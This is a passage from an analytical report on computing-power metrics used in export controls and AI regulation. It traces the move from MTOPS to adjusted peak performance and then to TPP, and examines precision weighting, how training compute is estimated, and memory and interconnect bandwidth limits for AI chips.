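The committee also considered power dissipation. Japan used a ratio of watts per MTOPS to the size of a computer's box to assess environmental effects. The committee rejected this after a brief study because two computers with equal performance could have different ratios if they had different boxes, power supplies or disk drives. The ratio also included MTOPS, so exporters would still have had to calculate that score, with all its faults.

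The third option was to set limits by a benchmark, a standard program used to compare computers. The committee suggested LINPACK, which solves large systems of linear equations, and called it an accepted industry standard. But it objected that the result changes with the operating system, and an exporter may not know which one the buyer will use. Some manufacturers doubted that the industry would ever agree on a benchmark, and said designers could get around any benchmark the government picked. The committee still thought LINPACK deserved further study for machines of around 100,000 MTOPS.

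None of the three would have solved the problem of clusters. The Defense Department was considering controlling computers by the bandwidth between processor and main memory instead. This would have separated ordinary machines from traditional supercomputers, a market of perhaps 300 machines a year. The next unit was meant to draw much the same distinction without measuring bandwidth.

### Adjusted peak performance

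MTOPS stayed in use for another five years, and its formula became harder to apply. In April 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) had to add guidance for computers in which each processor can reach some parts of memory faster than others. Some calculations required confidential details of a computer's design, and experts couldn't always agree on the score even when they had those details.

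In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed to replace MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), a formula that the United States and Japan had proposed. The United States adopted APP on 24 April 2006. A rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) removed the last references to MTOPS from the US regulations in November 2007.

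The new formula fits on one line:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is how many trillion 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications a processor can perform per second. The exporter calculates R by multiplying the operations per clock cycle by the clock frequency. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A vector processor applies a single instruction to a long row of numbers, which suits many scientific problems. To qualify as one, a processor needs at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers (small storage areas inside the processor) that hold at least 64 numbers each.

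The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the reasons for this design. MTOPS hadn't separated vector supercomputers, which mattered most for national security, from systems built out of cheap processors, partly because it counted operations on short words. By then ordinary processors had multimedia instructions that performed many of these operations at once, and counting them overstated a machine's capability for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The invented processor's extra third is a mild example of this overstatement. Under APP its 32-bit operations add nothing, and it scores 0.3 × 2 × 0.001, or 0.0006 WT.

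The weights roughly adjust for how much useful work a computer does. Each is in effect a utilisation rate that the government fixed in advance for a whole class of computers. The bureau chose 0.9 after looking at important applications and LINPACK results, and 0.3 as a "rough approximation" of how other machines compared across a range of applications. Officials had also considered including memory or interconnect bandwidth, but those options were hard to define or required even more confidential data than MTOPS did.

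A fixed weight can't account for performance differences within a class of processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security concedes in its guide that a better compiler (the program that translates code for the machine) and careful tuning can sometimes double a computer's performance, a difference as large as the error the 1997 meeting found in MTOPS. The weights also create a sharp cutoff, so a processor whose registers hold 63 numbers instead of 64 gets a third of the score for the same peak speed.

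APP is mostly as simple to use as promised, since exporters can usually calculate it from published specifications. The exception is reconfigurable chips. Their speed depends on how the user arranges their circuits after purchase, so their score is based on the manufacturer's own experience of what they can do.

### One processor in two kinds of machine

The bureau's guide has worked examples for several computers of the time. One uses AMD's Opteron, a common server processor. It runs at 2.6 GHz and performs two 64-bit operations per cycle, so its peak speed is 0.0052 trillion operations per second. It isn't a vector processor, so its score is 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. A server with four of them scores 0.00624 WT.

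The next table compares two supercomputers from the guide with 256 of those servers connected by Ethernet. The first licensing limit under the new unit was 0.75 WT.

| Computer | Processors | Peak 64-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Weight | Part that counts | Score (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opteron servers on Ethernet | 1,024 | 5.3 | 0.3 | One server | 0.00624 |
| Cray XT3 | 1,024 | 5.3 | 0.3 | Whole machine | 1.60 |
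| NEC SX-8 | 512 | 8.2 | 0.9 | Whole machine | 7.37 |

The Cray XT3 has the same number of Opterons as the servers, running at the same speed, but its score is 256 times as high. This is because exporters have to add up the processors in a machine with a proprietary high-speed network, but not those in a cluster connected by an industry-standard one such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. If clusters still performed about a third as well as purpose-built machines, as Livermore had estimated in 2000, the real difference in performance was closer to a factor of three.

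The Bureau of Industry and Security knew about this gap. It based the 0.75 limit partly on what the government could control, and noted that Chinese clusters of ordinary computers were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest. It was practical to license exports of the Cray XT3 but not to stop people from connecting ordinary servers, so the new unit excluded clusters.

That was a reasonable enforcement policy, but putting it in the unit meant that the score no longer measured how much computing power a buyer had. The bureau could have defined a unit that added up all the processors and then exempted clusters on standard networks from the licence requirement. Unlike APP, the remote-access rule of 2026 adds up the TPP of whole data centres, because the government now wants to limit the total.

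Officials also had to convert some smaller US limits that had no Wassenaar equivalent to the new unit. For each one, they found a chip whose MTOPS score was about equal to the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. They used Intel's 386, a processor from the 1980s, to convert a limit of 6 MTOPS to 0.00001 WT.

The result of such a conversion depends on the chip. Suppose a second invented processor has a clock a third faster than the first but runs no faster with 32-bit numbers. Both score 2,333 MTOPS, but the first scores 0.0006 WT and the second 0.0008 WT. A limit converted with the second chip would be a third higher than one converted with the first.

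### Why the unit says little about AI chips

APP rates computers for 64-bit scientific simulation, so the shorter operations that AI developers now use don't count towards the score. An accelerator that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has no 64-bit hardware scores zero WT. Yet its TPP is 16,000, more than three times the 4,800 at which the US chip control applies.

Many AI chips can do some 64-bit arithmetic, so they get an APP score, but it reflects a part of the chip that AI training hardly uses. A manufacturer could double a chip's 16-bit speed without changing its APP. It could also replace 64-bit circuits with 16-bit ones, which would lower the score while making the chip better for AI.

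The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide contains an early sign of this weakness. Sun's T2000 server had a processor with eight cores for whole-number work, which shared a single floating-point unit. Together the cores could complete only eight floating-point additions every 26 cycles. The T2000 scored 0.00011 WT, about a fourteenth of one Opteron core's score, although it was capable at jobs that needed little floating-point arithmetic.

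As a "thought experiment", the guide describes a future server in which an ordinary processor is attached to a specialised chip with 64 floating-point engines working in parallel. The specialised chip contributes almost nine-tenths of the server's 0.0864 WT. AI servers now divide work between processors and accelerators in quite a similar way, except that the engines in the guide's example use 64-bit numbers.

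MTOPS would have reflected the change to shorter numbers, since it counted a 16-bit operation as half of a 64-bit one. In 2006 the bureau removed short operations because including them had "no offsetting benefit to national security". That was a fair judgement about the simulations it cared about at the time. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the separate controls on advanced computing chips that the bureau introduced in October 2022 and revised a year later. Their unit, TPP, again counts short operations, weighted by bit length.

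Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT) was still in the regulations alongside the newer unit in August 2026, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the limit for computers from 29 to 70 WT, effective 14 March 2023. The limit was raised because large servers with 32 processor sockets were getting close to it and banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted more powerful database machines, not because of AI. The Wassenaar members expected 70 WT to leave enough room for a few years' growth.

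## Counting operations done in different number formats

An H100 running at its peak for an hour performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations on 16-bit numbers, or 7.1 × 10¹⁸ on 8-bit numbers. US chip controls treat these as equal amounts of computing power, because total processing performance (TPP) multiplies each operation by its bit length. Rules for training runs instead treat the second amount as twice the first. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues give the same advice in their JRC study.

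An 8-bit operation is therefore worth half a 16-bit one in Washington and exactly as much in Brussels.

### Calculating TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set out the formula in its October 2023 rule. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, still has the same one:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, the step a chip repeats when it multiplies matrices. The 2 is there because data sheets count this step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so an exporter can usually just multiply the data sheet's speed by the number of bits.

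Under the technical notes, an operation's bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, regardless of the length of the running total C. Multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one therefore counts as an 8-bit operation. If a chip supports several formats, the exporter uses the one with the highest score. The speed is the highest dense rate in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

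The exporter also has to add up the scores of all the processing units on the integrated circuit. Nvidia's B200 has two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, and its TPP of 36,000 covers both, so a manufacturer can't halve a score by splitting a chip in two and packaging the halves together. For a server, licence applicants add up the scores of the chips inside, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, so a server with eight H100s comes to about 126,600.

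For a single H100, the two main formats give almost the same result:

- 16 bits: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The small difference comes from rounding. The H200, which has the same arithmetic speed but more memory, has a TPP of 15,830 in either format if the exporter uses the more exact figures in AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC*. Nvidia had published sparse rates for the H200, and AMD halved them to compare the chip fairly with its own. An exporter who forgot to halve them would get a TPP of about 31,700, well above the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review of exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that limit with the H200 in mind.

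AMD's MI325X, the other chip the bureau names, performs 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores 20,919, which is 0.4 percent below the limit. Because the rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, the chip would exceed the limit if AMD rounded its speed up to 2,630 trillion in a brochure.

The January 2026 rule also requires an independent US laboratory to confirm a chip's stated TPP, memory and interconnect figures before each shipment to China, using a sample that the laboratory chooses. TPP is now used in tax law as well. A January 2026 tariff text, reposted by Gomsa (2026), defines some of the chips it covers by a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 combined with a range of memory bandwidth.

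TPP corrects a fault in MTOPS, which gave an 8-bit operation five-sixths of the weight of a 16-bit one. The H100's 8-bit hardware would have raised the chip's score by two-thirds under MTOPS, but does not raise it under TPP.

### Chips whose score depends on the format

TPP is the same in every format only if halving the number of bits exactly doubles the speed. That was true of the A100, which scores 4,992 with 16-bit numbers, 8-bit integers and 4-bit integers. Some newer chips don't follow this pattern. The table uses dense rates from Nvidia's and AMD's published specifications, in trillions of operations per second. Rubin has two rows because Nvidia gives two 4-bit speeds for it.

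| Chip | 8-bit rate | TPP at 8 bits | Shorter format | Rate in that format | TPP in that format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | FP4 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 5,000 | 40,000 | FP4 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 5,033 | 40,264 | FP6 | 10,066 | 60,396 |
| Nvidia Rubin, training | 17,500 | 140,000 | FP4 | 35,000 | 140,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin, inference | 17,500 | 140,000 | FP4 | 50,000 | 200,000 |

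Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its official score is 60,000 instead of 40,000. The MI355X gets nearly the same score because it processes 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones, and the extra two bits raise the result by half. AMD markets both formats mainly for running finished models (inference). A third of either chip's score reflects speed that a customer training in 8 bits doesn't use.

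Rubin is harder to classify because Nvidia's higher figure, for inference, relies on hardware that compresses data as the chip works. Under the technical notes, exporters should use the rate for dense matrices, but the notes don't specify whether a dense matrix still counts as dense if the chip compresses it during the computation. Counting it as dense would raise Rubin's score by 60,000, which is nearly four times the score of an H100.

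These differences already affect the remote-access rule, whose threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. A data centre reaches that threshold with 200 Blackwell Ultras, but would need 300 if the regulations used the 8-bit score.

### Estimating the operations in a training run

Developers have two ways to estimate a training run's total. The hardware-based method works from the equipment:

C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

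At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 working in 16 bits performs 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 operations an hour, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, therefore takes 70 million H100-hours. In 8 bits the chip works twice as fast, so the same number of operations takes 35 million.

The architecture-based method is the rule of six FLOP per parameter for each token:

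C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter per token. Parameters that the developer has frozen need only four, because there is no adjustment to calculate.

The rule of six leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. This computation grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the rule's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6 percent, but only about 5 percent of that model's training used very long texts.

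The European Commission tries to avoid larger gaps by limiting the formula to models whose number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of their context length in tokens. Practically every language model passes that test. The test appears to be a mistake, because the paper the Commission cites for the formula, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), compares a twelfth of the context length with the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A model with 8 billion parameters might have a width of about 4,000. If its developer trained it entirely on texts of 131,000 tokens, the true number of operations would be at least double what the formula gives.

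The hardware-based method can also mislead, because utilisation is meaningful only relative to a particular peak. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million chip-hours to pre-train V3 on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same speed in these formats. The rule of six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 343 trillion per second on each chip. That is a respectable 35 percent of the 16-bit peak but only 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. An outsider who knew that V3 was trained in FP8 and assumed the usual 40 percent utilisation would get 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the architecture-based figure.

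Runs that mix formats make this worse. Suppose a Blackwell Ultra performs 84 percent of its operations in 4 bits and the rest in 16 bits. Even with perfect utilisation, it would average about 8,300 trillion operations per second, because the slower 16-bit operations take up more than half the time. When chips handle several formats at once and a developer can't separate them, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the shortest format as a cautious assumption. In this example, that assumption would overstate the total by a factor of 1.8.

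### How far the two estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a spread of ±0.68. These developers disclose the most, so the gap may be wider for others.

The Commission's 30 percent tolerance is a share of the reported figure, so whether a 1.4-fold gap falls within it depends on which number the developer reports. If one method gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ and the other 1.4 × 10²⁵, a developer who reports the lower figure when the higher one is correct is off by 40 percent. A developer who reports the higher figure when the lower one is correct is off by 29 percent, which is just within the tolerance. Erben and colleagues propose reporting an average of the two. Their main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which here is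 1.18 × 10²⁵ and is at most 18 percent off either way. Their annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives almost the same figure, 1.17 × 10²⁵.

Averaging works less well when the estimates are far apart. If they differ by a factor of 2.1, the geometric mean can be 44 percent too low.

One of the European Commission's worked examples shows how inaccurate a hardware-based estimate can be. "Model H", a language model with one billion parameters, took 370,000 H100-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation at the 16-bit peak and gets 6.5 × 10²³ operations. By the rule of six, a model that small would need 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other language model in the annex uses.

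The size and hours match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta says it trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives about 6.6 × 10²² operations, a tenth of the Commission's figure. The difference may be because some of the hours went into running the larger models whose outputs Llama 3.2 1B learned from, or because utilisation was far below 50 percent. The two methods put the model on opposite sides of 10²³, the threshold for a "general-purpose" model that this example was meant to help justify.

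An architecture-based estimate is the better starting point when the developer knows the model's details, because it doesn't require guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulators, mainly because it is simple, covers any training technique and doesn't require companies to reveal their designs. Those are good reasons to use it as an outside check, but its accuracy depends on the utilisation figure, so regulators should ask for a measured figure and the peak speed it refers to.

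### Operations the chip skips

Models and chips save work by skipping operations in two ways, and both can distort a count.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. For its 14.8 trillion training tokens, counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put V3 far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters. The Commission's version of the formula counts all parameters, but it applies only to dense models, which use all of them for every token.

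The other kind of skipping uses the pattern of zeros behind Nvidia's sparse rates. Erben and colleagues want developers to count only the operations on non-zero numbers, and for hardware-based estimates they say to substitute the corresponding peak speed. The dense rate gives the right count, because the sparse rate includes multiplications by zero that the chip never performs. But a developer could easily take "corresponding peak speed" to mean the sparse rate in the brochure. Training-run rules and TPP can both use the dense rate.

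### How much learning an operation buys

Erben and colleagues justify counting operations equally across number formats by saying that precision makes only a marginal difference to models trained with the same number of operations. Their example compares 32-bit formats with 16-bit ones. The harder cases are 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and some experiments have now tested both directly.

The best-known test of 8-bit training is in DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024. DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, once in FP8 and once in 16 bits, on roughly a trillion tokens each. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit loss.

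The longest published comparison for 4-bit training is in Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format, and once in FP8. To make 4-bit training work, Nvidia kept about 16 percent of the main layers in 16 bits, rounded some numbers randomly to avoid a systematic bias, and spread out extreme values before converting them to 4 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 percent higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and about 1.5 percent higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model scored 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model was slightly worse at coding.

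A loss gap of 1.5 percent can stand for a lot of computation, because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. In the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to computation to the power of −0.05. By that law, the 4-bit run learned as much as an 8-bit run that used 26 percent fewer operations. A later law by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) includes a floor that loss can't fall below, and by that law the shortfall is about half. Each 4-bit operation was therefore worth between about 0.5 and 0.74 of an 8-bit one. Both laws come from older models and different data, so these conversions are rough. The same conversions applied to DeepSeek's test make an 8-bit operation worth at least 0.9 of a 16-bit one.

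| Format | Weight in TPP | Weight in training-run rules | Rough value from these experiments, by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 bits | 0.5 | 1 | At least 0.9 |
| 4 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.45 to 0.7 |

A 4-bit operation would be worth almost as much as an 8-bit one if we measured by MMLU-Pro score instead of loss. But a single test score is a coarse measure, and I'd give more weight to the loss.

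The worth of an operation can also differ between formats of the same bit length. Nvidia trained a model with 8 billion parameters in both NVFP4 and MXFP4, an industry-standard 4-bit format. The MXFP4 run needed 36 percent more tokens, and so 36 percent more operations, to reach the same loss. The main difference between the formats is that each scale factor is shared by 16 numbers in NVFP4 and by 32 in MXFP4. TPP and equal counting both give operations in the two formats the same weight. Training to the same loss in each format and comparing the number of operations is also the most direct way to measure what an operation is worth, because it needs no scaling law.

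In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues fitted a formula to 465 small training runs at different precisions. They assumed that the computing needed rises in proportion to bit length, which is also how TPP weights operations. They found that the best precision for a given computing budget was about 7 to 8 bits. With longer numbers, the extra bits use more computing but add little, and with much shorter ones, developers need a bigger model to make up for the lost precision. Their largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and they didn't have Nvidia's newer 4-bit techniques, so the optimum may be lower by now.

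All of this evidence is limited because the training runs were small. Nvidia's run with a 12-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nvidia has since chosen NVFP4 for the larger models in its Nemotron 3 family, which suggests that it expects the method to work at larger scales.

For training runs, the results support counting all operations equally, whatever their bit length. If the EU weighted operations by bit length, a developer who switched from 16 bits to 8 could perform twice as many operations under the same threshold and get nearly twice as much learning from them. Equal counting overstates 4-bit runs, perhaps by a factor of two, but that error brings a few extra models under review rather than exempting large ones.

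For chips, TPP understates how much short formats help with training. By TPP, an H100 is 3.2 times as powerful as an A100. But the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point hardware, so a developer who trains in FP8 on the H100 and in 16 bits on the A100 gets 6.3 times as many operations per second from the H100, each worth nearly as much as a 16-bit operation. A B200 is about 7 times as powerful as an A100 by TPP, but it performs 29 times as many operations per second in its shortest format. With the values in the table and equal utilisation, its real advantage in training is between 13 and 20 times.

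Bit-length weighting is still useful in practice because a chip's score doesn't jump when its designer adds a format of half the length that runs at the usual doubled speed. A weighting based on learning would be more accurate for training, but the bureau would have to revise it whenever somebody found a better way to train in 4 bits.

### One-bit models

Weighting is most contested for models that store each parameter in about one bit. BitNet (Wang et al., 2023) restricts each parameter to +1 or −1. Multiplying by either value only keeps or flips a sign, so the chip can replace most multiplications with additions.

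Erben and colleagues suggest that BitNet could cut the coefficient in the rule of six from 6 to as little as 0.16. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they use energy figures of 7.66 units for an ordinary 16-bit model and 0.20 for BitNet. The ratio is 38.3, and 6 divided by 38.3 is 0.16. This lower coefficient is inconsistent with their advice in the same passage to count the operations actually performed, and with their annex, which says to count all operations equally regardless of precision.

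One problem is that the energy figures are for inference, according to a footnote in the study. Inference consists of forward passes, which account for only two of the six operations. When developers train a BitNet model, they keep a higher-precision copy of the weights and also calculate the adjustments in higher precision. If the forward pass used 38.3 times less energy and the backward pass stayed the same, the coefficient would be 4 + 2/38.3, or about 4.05.

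The bigger problem is that energy use doesn't measure the number of operations. BitNet's additions use very little energy, but the chip still performs about one addition per parameter per token. Removing the multiplications from the forward pass would lower the coefficient from 6 to 5. Removing them from the backward pass as well, which BitNet doesn't do, would lower it to 3. No way of counting operations gives a coefficient near 0.16. An energy-based coefficient would also change with each new manufacturing process, and by the same logic FP8 runs would count for less, which the annex rules out.

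The choice of coefficient greatly affects which models are covered. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens reaches 10²⁵ operations at about 46 billion parameters if the coefficient is 6, but would need 1.7 trillion parameters if it is 0.16. Hardly any one-bit models would be covered at the lower coefficient.

There is some evidence that a one-bit operation contributes more to learning than a value of one thirty-eighth implies. In 2025 Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Each of its weights is −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits. Microsoft reported results close to those of ordinary open models of similar size. The comparison isn't controlled, since the other models used different data and methods, but the results would be very hard to reconcile with a value that low.

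A coefficient of 5 or 6 is therefore the sensible choice, though the law's wording can still affect which operations count. BitNet's forward pass mostly adds 8-bit integers, but the EU's threshold is in floating-point operations. Read literally, the AI Act might exclude those additions, while California's law counts them because it covers integer operations too. For the same arithmetic on a chip, TPP clearly counts each operation as 8, because the longest input has 8 bits.

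## Accounting for memory, interconnect and linked machines

Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same arithmetic hardware, so they have the same total processing performance (TPP). The H200 can generate text for a single user about 43 percent faster because it reads from memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. No weighting of number formats would capture this difference, since the two chips perform the same number of operations per second in every format.

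### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate how much of a chip's peak speed a program can use with the roofline rule, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of operations a program performs on each byte it fetches from memory. It depends mainly on the program, while peak speed and bandwidth depend on the chip. Dividing peak speed by bandwidth gives the break-even point, below which the arithmetic units have to wait for data. At 16-bit precision, the break-even point is 295 operations per byte for the H100 and 206 for the H200.

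Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations. At 16 bits, the chip has to read two matrices and write a third, about 400 million bytes if it moves each number only once. That is about 2,700 operations per byte, far above either chip's break-even point. Both chips can therefore reach their peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the H200's faster memory doesn't speed up the calculation.

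A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's parameters. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs one operation per byte it reads. An H100 can read at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, which limits it to 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of 1 percent of its peak.

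Companies that serve models avoid this by processing many users' requests together. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every user's next token, so serving 100 users at once raises the figure to about 100 operations per byte. The table gives attainable speeds at 16 bits, in trillion FLOP/s, using the manufacturers' published bandwidths. It includes AMD's MI325X.

| Chip | 1 operation per byte (one user) | 100 operations per byte (100 users) | 1,000 operations per byte (training) |
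|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 335 | 989 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 480 | 989 |
| MI325X | 6.0 | 600 | 1,307 |

Training can include text generation. Developers of reasoning models have the model write many answers during training and reward the good ones. If an H100 spent half of a training run waiting for memory, an H200 would do the same run about 18 percent faster.

Memory capacity matters too, though it isn't in the formula. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. Each conversation needs additional working memory, about 2.7 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens in a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B. One H100 therefore has room for three such conversations, and one H200 for 26. Counting all the data each chip has to read, the H200 can produce nearly seven times as many tokens per second. In servers of eight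 chips, where the model takes up a much smaller share of the memory, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

The rule gives an upper limit, and real programs run below it, partly because chips in a cluster also wait for one another. The same formula applies to the links between chips if interconnect bandwidth replaces memory bandwidth and operations are counted per byte sent. At 450 gigabytes per second, an H100 has to perform about 2,200 operations for every byte it sends to stay busy. Over a typical connection between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second, it has to perform nearly 20,000.

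### One score or two limits

A regulator who wants to account for memory can combine it with arithmetic in a single score or set a separate limit for each. In its January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security chose separate limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of "total DRAM bandwidth". DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory, sits on separate pieces of silicon from the processor.

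| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 75% | 3,350 | 52% |
| H200 | 15,830 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

The H200 is about a quarter below the limits on both TPP and bandwidth, so Nvidia could raise either by a third without losing eligibility for case-by-case review. The MI325X, which only just meets the TPP limit, has 8 percent to spare in bandwidth.

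The bandwidth limit makes no difference for these four chips, because the only one that exceeds it also exceeds the TPP limit. It would matter for a chip with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory, a combination that would suit text generation. The bureau earlier tried a similar second limit, on interconnect bandwidth, but dropped it in 2023 after Nvidia designed chips to fit under it.

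The roofline rule is a good argument for separate limits on peak speed and bandwidth. Attainable speed can't rise unless one of the two rises, so a chip below both limits can't outperform a chip exactly at both limits, however many operations per byte the workload needs. The regulator therefore doesn't have to decide which workload matters.

A combined score requires that decision. If the score were attainable speed at 1,000 operations per byte, the H100 and H200 would score the same. At 100 operations per byte, the H200 would score 43 percent higher. Multiplying TPP by bandwidth avoids choosing a workload but lets designers trade one for the other. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 40,000 and a bandwidth of 3,250 gigabytes per second would have a slightly lower product than a chip at both of the January limits, but would train models almost twice as fast.

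Separate limits also have drawbacks. They treat a chip just over one limit and far below the other the same as one over both, so a manufacturer can lose the sale of a chip that is mediocre for most purposes. Officials can total the scores of all the chips in a data centre if each chip has one score, but two limits per chip don't give them a total or a way to rank a data centre with more arithmetic capacity against one with more bandwidth. Separate limits are still the safer choice for deciding which chips may be exported.

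The January rule deals with some obvious ways around the bandwidth limit. It counts the combined bandwidth to all DRAM chips, whether they share a package with the processor, as an H100's memory does, or sit elsewhere on the circuit board. A manufacturer therefore can't reduce the figure by moving the memory.

The one exception is traffic to DRAM over an interconnect, which doesn't count as DRAM bandwidth if the manufacturer has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. Applicants have to state interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, but the rule doesn't limit any of them. A chip that kept its data in a shared pool of memory outside the package could therefore have a low DRAM figure and a high interconnect figure. Officials would see both figures and could refuse the licence, because a chip below the limits qualifies only for case-by-case review.

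The figure for interconnect bandwidth also depends on the counting convention. The definition adds up traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections, so the H100's links to neighbouring chips count as at least 900 gigabytes per second, twice the one-way figure of 450.

### Chips with memory on the die

Some designers avoid DRAM by storing the model in SRAM, a faster memory built into the same silicon as the arithmetic units. The January rule covers only bandwidth between the processor and DRAM chips, so this SRAM adds nothing to a chip's score. The guarantee that two limits cover every workload therefore fails for these chips.

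The clearest example is the recent LPU chip from Groq, a chip designer whose technology Nvidia has licensed. The chip reads from its SRAM at 150 terabytes per second, 23 times the January limit, but uses no high-bandwidth DRAM. Its TPP is only about 9,600, so it would easily pass both tests. According to its summary, the January rule applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, so it would exclude newer designs because of when they went on sale, not because of their bandwidth.

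SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so each of these chips holds only about half a gigabyte. The 70-gigabyte model that fits on one H100 would need 140 of them. Even if the 140 chips worked one after another, they could produce about 2,100 tokens per second for a single user, ignoring delays between chips, compared with at most 48 for the H100. Together they have a TPP of about 1.3 million, 85 times that of an H100. A limit on single chips is therefore lenient for this design, while a limit on a data centre's total TPP is quite strict.

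Cerebras makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer. It holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM and counts as a single integrated circuit. The bandwidth limit doesn't cover its on-die memory either, but its TPP is far above the limit of 21,000.

Replacing "DRAM" with "memory" in the definition would put almost every modern AI chip over the limit, because ordinary chips also use small amounts of SRAM as a workspace. An H100, for example, can read about 30 terabytes per second from the SRAM next to its arithmetic units. A better definition would count bandwidth only from memory big enough to hold a useful share of a model. The regulator would then need to set a minimum amount of memory and decide whether it applied to one chip or to a group of chips that split a model between them.

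The more ambitious answer is to measure each architecture separately. The argument for this in 2026 is that graphics chips no longer represent the whole market, and different designs have different bottlenecks. A graphics chip often waits for data from DRAM, while Groq's design depends on the links between many small chips. D-Matrix performs calculations inside the memory. Taalas builds the parameters of one model into the circuits, so its chip doesn't have to fetch them but can't run any other model. On this view, trends in FLOP/s or DRAM bandwidth are a poor guide to how much computing power is available, and each class of chip needs its own profile of bottlenecks.

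The way operators combine chips adds to the problem, because it can raise output without changing any chip's peak figures. Reading a user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer takes a lot of memory bandwidth. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for reading prompts, leaving other chips to write the answers. Dividing the work this way lets both kinds of chip spend more of their time working.

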